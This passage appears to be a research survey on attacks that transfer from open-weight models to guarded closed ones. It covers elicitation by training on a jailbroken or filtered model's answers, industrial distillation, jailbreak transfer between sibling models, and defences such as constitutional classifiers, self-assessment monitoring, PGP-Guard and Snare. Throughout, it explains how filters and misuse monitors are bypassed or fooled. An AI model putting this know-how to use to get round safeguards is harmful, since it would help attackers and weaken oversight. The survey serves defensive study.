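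The team showed specialists in chemical weapons 120 pairs of answers, drawn from four of the eight tasks, and asked which answer in each pair would be more effective. The anchored comparison matched their choices 88% of the time. The rubric matched them 75% of the time, only slightly better than always choosing the longer answer, which matched them 72% of the time. The team used the anchored comparison for its main results and asked all the models for answers of similar length. Under the rubric, Llama 3.3 70B's gain would have been 61.5%.

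A more serious weakness of the anchored comparison was that it missed about half of the errors in a test, any of which might have made the instructions useless. The team had another model insert realistic but critical mistakes into strong answers, then checked whether the scores fell. The anchored comparison caught 50.9% of the mistakes, and the rubric caught 10.5%.

This makes it hard to say what recovering 39% of the gap would mean in practice. Suppose a hypothetical procedure has ten steps, all of which have to be right. The open model gets each step right 70% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, and the strong model 95% of the time, so training closes 40% of the gap in accuracy per step. If errors are independent, the open model's chance of getting all ten steps right rises from about 3% to 11%, compared with 60% for the strong model. That closes only 14% of the gap in completing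 the whole procedure, but it almost quadruples the attacker's chance of success.

The comparison also depends on the jailbroken Claude performing at its best. If the jailbreak had made it worse, the gap would look too small and the open model's progress too large. The team checked this on 20 harmless tasks, and Claude scored slightly higher with the jailbreak (2.85) than without it (2.75).

### Knowledge, style or elicitation?

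Claude's answers could have improved the open model in at least three ways. They could have taught it facts it didn't know. They could have taught it to write in Claude's thorough style, which might impress a judge without helping an attacker. Or they could have taught it to make better use of what it already knew, which is what researchers usually mean by elicitation.

To test whether style explained the effect, the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers to questions from other fields. These answers were similar in length and layout, so they should have worked about as well if style were responsible. The table shows how much of the gap each kind of training data recovered.

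| Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmful questions on the same subject, excluding the substances in the test | 50.9% |
| Harmless questions from the closest field | 33.7% |
| Harmless questions from the same branch of science, but with less direct relevance | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Two other fields within the same science | 7.4% and 11.2% |

Answers from more distant fields helped much less, which is good evidence that most of the gain didn't come from style. The difference between the two closest harmless fields is small enough that it could be due to chance. The figure for biology is inflated because one of the eight tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological weapon. Even the small gains from distant fields may not have come from style, since the tasks also required general skills such as laboratory safety and checking a product's purity.

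In another test, to estimate roughly how much a model can pick up from examples alone, the team put some of Claude's answers in the open model's prompt without training it on them. The best result was 17.5%, with 20 examples, and adding more didn't help. Examples in a prompt can show a model what a thorough answer looks like, so a good part of the 38.8% may have come from learning that. But the examples also contained some information about the field, and the two experiments selected their data differently.

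The evidence on knowledge is mixed. Training on harmless answers can teach a model something dangerous, but it can also make the model forget. The team checked whether the model's answers to four tasks included a central fact needed for a correct answer. On one task, the share of answers that included the fact rose from 0% before training to 11% afterwards. On another, it fell from 23% to 0%. It hardly changed on the other two.

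When the team supplied the missing fact in the prompt, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, and improved much more on two tasks. So the training seems to have made the model better at the field as a whole. "Elicitation" is a slightly misleading name for this mixture of new skill, some new knowledge and better use of old knowledge.

The mixture helps predict where else the attack would work. Harmless examples can help if the open model mostly needs practice at working through a technical problem, but probably not if it lacks particular facts that appear only in dangerous material. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues list as an open question whether the attack would work in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology.

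### What a filter can't see

Answers to the harmful questions in the table, which the team got by jailbreaking Claude, recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless questions prepared in the same way. Safeguards that forced an attacker to use harmless data would therefore have reduced her gain by about a third. A newer guarded model could more than make up for that loss.

A more accurate filter wouldn't necessarily help. Many filters check one question or answer at a time and block it if it would help someone do harm. In this attack, every answer is harmless on its own, so an accurate filter of this kind would allow it. The danger comes from the collection of answers and what the attacker does with it, neither of which is visible in a single answer.

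Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried the attack on a version of Claude with experimental filters that Anthropic had built to block these same eight tasks. The filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, and they blocked 99.92% of the team's original harmless questions. But the team found another set of harmless questions that the system would answer, and collected about 4,000 answers. Training on these recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for training on answers from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, without the filters, to the original kind of question.

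A company that used only filters to stop this would have to refuse questions about a whole area of ordinary science and its everyday uses. The results for different fields suggest that it would only have to block material close to the dangerous subject, but nearly all the people it turned away would still be students, researchers and businesses with legitimate questions.

A company can also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a prompt used to copy a model's abilities may look benign by itself, but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An elicitation attack may be too small to stand out this way. The main experiment used 5,000 questions, which one person could spread over several accounts and weeks.

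### Collecting answers on a large scale

It is unknown whether anyone has used guarded models' answers to build a weapon, but companies have reportedly collected such answers on a large scale to improve their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 3,200 times the 5,000 questions in the main elicitation experiment. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and at that rate an attacker would need only eight accounts to collect 5,000 answers.

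In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly three million a day.

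China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, so the evidence doesn't come only from the accusers. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation.

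For an attacker, the reports mainly show that collecting thousands of answers from a guarded model was practical in 2026, though it may since have become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new measures had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but that figure comes from early evidence about large campaigns. Attackers can also use the same harmless answers to train a surrogate to imitate the guarded model, which can help jailbreaks transfer from the surrogate to the guarded model.

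An attacker may not have to collect the answers herself, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If those models learned from Claude or GPT, anyone who downloads and unlocks one gets whatever ability it picked up. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. It also says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

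## Should a developer release an open sibling of a closed model?

Several companies that sell closed models also publish open ones. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, Google publishes its Gemma models alongside Gemini, and Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept others, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites Meta's Muse Glimmer as an open model small enough to run on a personal device.

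A company planning such a release has to consider what people could do with the open model, but the release may also expose other models. Attackers can study the open model in private and may find weaknesses that the company's closed models share. Other companies will build products on the open weights, and anyone will be able to inspect the model they started from.

Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, so the decision to release one is final. Licences are a poor substitute for being able to withdraw a model, since people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. If a company learns a year later that its open model helps attackers jailbreak its closed ones, it can change only the closed ones.

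### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

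The team used reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, some about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI's researchers then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, at the time one of the company's strongest closed models. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well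 on average. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests at least one rival scored close to the version that OpenAI planned to release. The team didn't fine-tune the rivals for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them, and said this finding contributed to the decision to release the model. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the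 net new harm "limited".

OpenAI had outsiders review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the level of ability at which it would class a model as high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them.

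This work measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become by itself. OpenAI doesn't appear to have tested whether gpt-oss helps anyone attack its closed models. In the published work, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 but didn't attack o3 with prompts prepared on gpt-oss. The closest test, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), found that the gpt-oss models and the closed o4-mini resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. That doesn't show whether the same prompts work on both, because two models can fail equally often on completely different prompts.

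The question was worth testing because the model card describes a lot that gpt-oss has in common with OpenAI's closed models. Its vocabulary extends the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous training data, and gpt-oss's later training was similar enough to o3's to give it a "personality" like that of the models in ChatGPT. However, the card describes a separate training run and doesn't suggest that gpt-oss started from a closed model's weights.

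### Does Gemma expose Gemini?

Google's models have been tested more directly. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, studied an attacker who sends the same harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to answer. They trained an image generator for each of four open models that accept images, then tried the resulting jailbreak images on four closed models. Where possible, they attacked each closed model with images made using an open model from the same company.

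The table shows success rates on AdvBench. For the last column, Xiang and colleagues trained the four image generators together, so that each specialised in the requests it handled best.

| Closed target | Open stand-in | Generators trained separately | Generators trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4 13B | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL 7B | 43.6% | 51.2% |
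| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V 9B | 52.1% | 61.2% |

At least one of the four closed models gave a harmful answer to 86.8% of the requests when the generators had trained together.

The attack succeeded least often against Gemini, even though Gemini's stand-in came from the same company. GPT-4o's stand-in, MiniGPT-4, came from elsewhere, though it contains Vicuna, the chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers. The success rates could differ simply because some targets refuse more readily than others. To test whether it matters how closely related the models are, a researcher has to keep the same target and change the stand-in. Xiang and colleagues tried random pairings and report that their chosen pairs worked better, but they don't say by how much. The chosen pairs also included siblings from two other companies, so the result doesn't show whether pairing Gemma with Gemini helped. Gemma 3 also came out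 about a year after Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the two may not be especially closely related.

Wu and colleagues prepared prompts on Qwen2.5 14B and tested them on Google's Gemma and Gemini models, among others. The prompts succeeded 32% to 43% of the time on four sizes of Gemma 3 and 36% to 48% of the time on three Gemini models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models were the most resistant of all. Gemma and Gemini may fail at similar rates because they share weaknesses, or because Google trains them to be about equally strict. Wu and colleagues say their results don't establish that family similarity plays a causal role.

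The evidence that an open model exposes its company's closed models is weak, whereas the choice of attack makes a large difference. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven ways of preparing prompts on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Success rates ranged from 2.0% with GCG to 64.0% with the paper's own method on OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 2.7% to 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker with a good method can already break a closed model often by using a rival company's open model.

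### What happens when only the ancestry changes?

Outsiders can't vary how Google or OpenAI trains its models, but they can train small models of their own. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They made two versions of each base model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times each.

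The table shows how closely two models' weaknesses matched. The second column is the correlation between the two models' rates of failing to refuse each prompt, corrected for sampling noise. The third takes the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and compares how often they worked on the other. The fourth shows how many of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other.

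| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of the best prompts, relative to the first model | Highly reliable prompts that stay so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the drop comes from using a separate run, and also changing the data adds little. When the team repeated one run with the same initial random weights and data order, the new models' correlation with the old ones was only about 0.84. Two models therefore need to share the finished base model, not just the training recipe, to fail on nearly the same prompts.

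For an attacker, the practical difference is smaller than these correlations suggest. The best of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Yet the strongest prompts worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. Not knowing which template is best would matter mainly to an attacker with only one attempt.

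This may understate the value of a separate run, because Chang and colleagues used ready-made prompts. A prompt that an attacker optimises on one model may depend more on that model's quirks. The experiment also tested only models with up to one billion parameters, and nobody has repeated it at the size of gpt-oss-120b.

The first row is worrying for companies that build products on open weights, since their models share the published base model. Chang and colleagues could also identify which of the 75 training runs a model came from by its pattern of refusals, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. An attacker might use a similar test to find out which open model a product was built on, although the team did not try it on models with different fine-tuning.

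### Can a developer make the open model a worse stand-in?

Training the open model separately from the closed one is the best-tested precaution. Its main benefit should be to prevent a corrupted copy of the open model from passing hidden faults to the closed one, which works best when the two start from the same weights. It may also make some jailbreaks less reliable. The drawback is the amount of computing required, as training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

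Training the open model on different data should protect private records used only for the closed model, because nobody can extract them from the open one. Nobody has measured how large this benefit is. Small changes to the data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but gpt-oss scored about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets.

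A company can also publish a model's weights but keep its data and training code secret. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering the release of each separately, because attackers can use any of them. Secrecy protects the data only partly, since researchers have recovered training examples from weights alone.

Giving the open model a different vocabulary from the closed one should make it harder to use a small unlocked model to steer the closed one. It would also prevent outsiders from using the open model's tokens to learn about the closed model's training data, as one researcher did with gpt-oss. But newer steering methods can translate between vocabularies, and nobody appears to have tested a separate vocabulary as a defence. OpenAI probably lost little by using the same vocabulary for both models, since it was already public.

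Giving the two models different safety training might stop jailbreaks from transferring, but no one has tested this directly. Chang and colleagues retrained some of their models with a second set of safety data. Models from the same run still agreed much more closely than models from separate runs, by almost the same margin as before. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one set of safety data, but this result doesn't show whether two models trained on different sets would share fewer jailbreaks. Using different safety training would also require a company with one best method to withhold it from one of its models.

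An attacker can undo some of these differences. Angell and colleagues trained an open model to imitate the target's harmless answers, which made it a better stand-in for the target. If a company makes its open model less like its closed one, it leaves more differences that an attacker could reduce with this kind of training.

The company could also delay releasing the open model until it has retired the closed models most similar to it. Jailbreaks found on the open model would then have to work on later closed models, which might not share its weaknesses. OpenAI left no such gap, releasing GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. No published study has measured how quickly a sibling's jailbreaks stop working on later closed models, although a company could measure this by testing old jailbreaks on each new version.

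Many companies release only a weaker model. This limits direct misuse, and a weaker model should also be less skilled at persuading a closed one to comply. Releasing only a weaker model is a poor defence against the other methods, because an attacker can use a small model to search for prompts or to steer a much larger model.

### The case for releasing it

Outside researchers need open models to find flaws that closed ones may share. Tan, Angell, Chang and their colleagues all relied on access to weights. If the weaknesses of gpt-oss do carry over to GPT-5, that helps attackers, but it also means a researcher who finds one can warn OpenAI about both models. The release does little to expose the closed models if few weaknesses carry over.

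Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness makes language models safer in the way it can make software safer. When enough people read a program's code, someone is likely to find each bug, and the maintainers can fix it. Language models have no simple, reliable patch. A developer would probably have to retrain the model to fix it robustly, and can't force people who run their own copies to add a filter.

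That objection is strong for the open model but weaker for its closed sibling, which the company can retrain or put behind a filter as soon as it learns of a flaw. Outside scrutiny of the open model may therefore help customers of the closed model most, while businesses that built on the open weights have to repair their own products. The gpt-oss model card points out that these businesses can fine-tune the model against jailbreaks they encounter. It also warns that gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at putting a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's, so a business can rely less on such instructions to prevent a jailbreak.

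Another argument for release is that attackers already have plenty of open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights in August 2026. Chinese developers had built seven of them. If one American company withholds a model, attackers lose only whatever that model would have added. For a given closed model, this is

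added exposure = ASR(best attack using the new open model) − ASR(best attack using only existing open models)

Nobody has published both numbers for gpt-oss and an OpenAI model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that 70% of their best conversations from gpt-oss-120b worked on GPT-5. Using gpt-oss added five percentage points if equally careful work on a Qwen model would have produced a rate of 65%, and 50 points if it would have produced a rate of 20%.

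Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond models already published. They warn that a series of releases could raise the risk from open models to a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear difference. Each developer would compare its model with the last one published and find only a small increase.

On present evidence, a developer has more reason to worry about what people will do with the open model itself than about how it could help them attack its closed siblings. Attackers can already use rivals' models as good surrogates, and using one from the same company seems to help modestly at most. But very few experiments support this judgement, and the most informative ones require access to closed models that only their developers have.

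### What policymakers have proposed

The American debate in 2026 was mostly about open-weight models in general. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in opposing broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Anthropic, which sells closed models, also opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*). In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

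Several proposals since then would encourage American releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for those who release them. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they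 publish it.

The tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose seems best suited to siblings. It would base how open a model can be on how safe the company has shown it to be, and a regulator could require that evidence to cover the effect on the model's closed relatives. A blanket rule would treat a close sibling of a widely used closed model like any other open model.

### Tests to run before release

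A developer has both models and can measure most of these effects before publishing anything:

- Prepare jailbreaks on the new model and on the best existing open models, with the same methods and effort, and try them all on the closed models. The difference is the added exposure.
- Train the new model to imitate the closed one's harmless answers, then repeat the comparison.
- Unlock the new model, train it to write jailbreaks, and see whether it beats other open models at persuading the closed ones.
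- Extract obscure memorised passages from the new model and check whether the closed model can reproduce them.
- Plant a harmless trait in a copy of the new model, have the copy write ordinary-looking data, and train a test version of the closed model on it.
- Train the unlocked model on the closed model's harmless answers, and compare the gain in dangerous ability with the gain for other open models.
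- Fine-tune the new model for several ordinary business uses and count how many of its jailbreaks still work.

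## How can a closed model be guarded against attacks prepared on a copy?

A company that runs a closed model sees every request its customers send. It can count refusals, slow down a customer who keeps rephrasing the same question, and close the account. An attacker who works on a copy avoids most of this, because she makes her failed attempts on her own computer.

The company can add a safeguard that the copy lacks. If a prompt then works on the copy but not on the service, the attacker has to continue her search on the service, where the company can see her failed attempts. The company can also disclose less about the model and check requests it has already answered for signs of attack.

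### Filters outside the model

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on shared representations, argues that safety training alone can't solve this problem. If the company strengthens the target's safety training, an attacker can train her surrogate to imitate the new version. A separate classifier isn't part of the model she imitates, and the company can audit or upgrade it without changing the model. The paper did not test such classifiers.

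Anthropic has published the most detailed tests. It wrote a "constitution" of rules about which content to allow, generated artificial conversations from those rules, and used them to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that increase on 5,000 real conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

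Checking requests and answers separately left a gap, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed it with a classifier that reads both together. To save computing, they then added a probe that reads Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the final score is

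z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a logit for how harmful the conversation looks.

The table compares four versions. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

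| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

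The clearest gain is the saving in computing. Anthropic says the latest system uses roughly 1% as much computing as the model itself. It is less certain that the latest system is more robust than the third, because at the rate weaknesses were found in the third system, the testers would have found only one or two in 198,000 attempts. The often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also compares two different measurements. In the table, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073%.

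The number of attempts matters most for an attacker with a copy. She has neither the probe nor the classifier, so she would have to make attempts like these on the live service. To train a stand-in for the filter, as Papernot and colleagues did for image classifiers, she would also have to send many requests that the filter might block.

Determined attackers can still succeed. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts using substantial effort and automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system, which work on most harmful questions in a field. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that an automated black-box attack could get past the classifiers on three Claude models while the models lost little of their ability. Anthropic's earlier statement that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak for the latest system therefore applies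 only to its own round of tests.

When someone finds a jailbreak, the company can respond quickly. In July 2026, a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

A filter can block only requests on the subjects it covers, and only in the traffic that passes through it. The classifiers in the table covered weapons of mass destruction, and would probably have missed most of the harmful requests in a general test set such as HarmBench. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic failed to switch on its biological weapons classifiers for one group of users, whose traffic went unfiltered for 11 months.

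Other companies also combine checks that need little compute with checks that need more. *Exstill* (2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini to catch misuse for hacking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies conversations according to a written policy. This reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its internal version examines.

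An attacker can't reproduce a company's private classifier. If the company instead guards its service with a public filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard, she can download the same filter and lacks only the company's policy. Similarly, if the company runs an open model unchanged and adds a probe, she can see the same internal activity and train a similar probe to practise against.

### Finding the attacks that succeed

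A prompt prepared on a copy may work on the original the first time, leaving no refusals for the company to notice. The company then has to find the attack among the conversations in which the model did not refuse.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to check its own conversations for misuse. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

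On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A 1% false-positive rate would still be too high for automatic blocking, because a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. The company therefore needs the priority scores to decide which flagged conversations people should read.

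The model under attack also assesses the conversation. Outsiders can't easily exploit this because they have no copy of Claude. If a company used the same method on an open model, an attacker could test on her own copy whether a prompt fooled the model both when it responded and when it assessed the conversation.

### Withholding token probabilities

A service can block steering by returning text without token probabilities. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 models returned enough of these probabilities for Wang and colleagues' attack, but providers can change what they disclose with each model, so that result doesn't show which services are exposed today.

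Withholding probabilities hurts honest customers, who use them to measure a model's confidence or to adapt its answers. A service could instead keep the probabilities but stop customers from choosing how an answer begins or continues. That would block the basic form of steering, but it would also prevent customers from using prepared openings to control an answer's format.

Neither restriction does much to stop other attacks. An attacker can still send a prompt that she prepared elsewhere, or train her own model on the text of the closed model's answers. She can also estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each word comes first, but this takes far more requests, which the company is more likely to notice.

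### Changing an open model before building on it

Three research defences use the way attacks transfer against the attacker. The first, PGP-Guard, protects a company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. Tan and colleagues propose that the company secretly rearrange the public model before fine-tuning it. In a part of the model that computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a fixed function applied to each number separately, the company chooses a secret reordering P and sets

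W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

The company multiplies some numbers in the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, by secret factors and divides the numbers paired with them by the same factors. The changes cancel, so the output stays the same. An attacker who studies the public model therefore sees different internals from those the company started with.

PGP-Guard lowered the success rate of the probe-guided attack on descendants of Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 18.2%. Circuit breakers, the next best defence on that model, lowered the rate only to 54.6%. Across all eight parent models, the attack succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time without PGP-Guard and 16.4% to 33.8% of the time with it. Ordinary performance changed little. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid code fell by three to four percentage points in two tests.

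Tan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence but not its secret. The attacker applied random rearrangements to the public model, fine-tuned a surrogate from each and attacked it. Across three parent models, the best of ten tries had an average success rate of 29.9%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary attack against PGP-Guard. Each try took about 12 hours on a graphics processor. This is a weak test, because a better attacker would look for prompts that work on many rearranged surrogates at once.

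It is also unclear why the defence works so well. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same answers as the public one, so the same prompts jailbreak both. A company that runs a public model without fine-tuning it would therefore get no protection. Reordering alone shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because standard training treats each weight the same way regardless of its position. The effect presumably comes from the scaling, which changes how far each training step moves the model. Other researchers should reproduce the result before companies rely on it.

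### Trying the prompt on a small model first

If jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones, a company can use a small model as a warning system. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, had models with only 125 to 135 million parameters write 20 draft replies to each incoming prompt. LlamaGuard 2, a public safety classifier, then judged each draft. The system blocked the prompt if

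(number of unsafe drafts) / (number of drafts) > 0.15

and otherwise passed it to the large model. The small model doesn't have to fall for the jailbreak every time. Harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few are suspicious.

This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with running LlamaGuard on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG but under 8% for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated mutation and produced prompts that transferred less well to small models. Compared with running LlamaGuard on the large model's finished answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, though it varied widely between models and attacks.

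The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for a full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. It classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as LlamaGuard reading only the prompt. Wrongly blocking the other 2% would still be a serious problem for a large service. That rate is 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest system, although the two tests used different prompts.

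Cai and colleagues did not test the screen against attackers who knew about it. They argue that such an attacker would struggle to find a prompt that works on the large model but not on the small one, because the two have different vocabularies. That would hinder a search that swaps individual tokens, but many attacks rewrite whole words or sentences. The small models and LlamaGuard are also public, so an attacker could run the entire screen privately and send only the prompts that pass. A company would do better to train its own small model and keep it private.

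### Leaving traces in the search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, try to control where the attacker's search leads. They choose 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tune a model so that adding one to a prompt looks like progress to the search. Let L(S) measure how unlikely the model is to give the harmful answer after an added string S, and let S′ be the same string with one token replaced by a trap. Two of the terms that the training reduces are

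max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ) and max(0, η − L(S′))

The first makes a trap token look better than an ordinary token by a margin γ. The second keeps the harmful answer unlikely even when the trap is present. The search should therefore either stall or produce a prompt containing traps. The company can detect such a prompt by measuring what fraction of its tokens come from the secret list.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. With Snare, 124 of 1,500 attempts succeeded and 109 of those left a detectable trace, so only 1% of attempts succeeded undetected. However, 91 of the traced successes came from a single attack. Only 18 of the 33 successes from the other four attacks left a trace.

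Snare adds no noticeable delay and uses little extra memory. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.23% of harmless inputs on Qwen and Llama but nearly 5% on Vicuna. Some scores on ability tests fell by about four percentage points, while one of Llama's rose by six.

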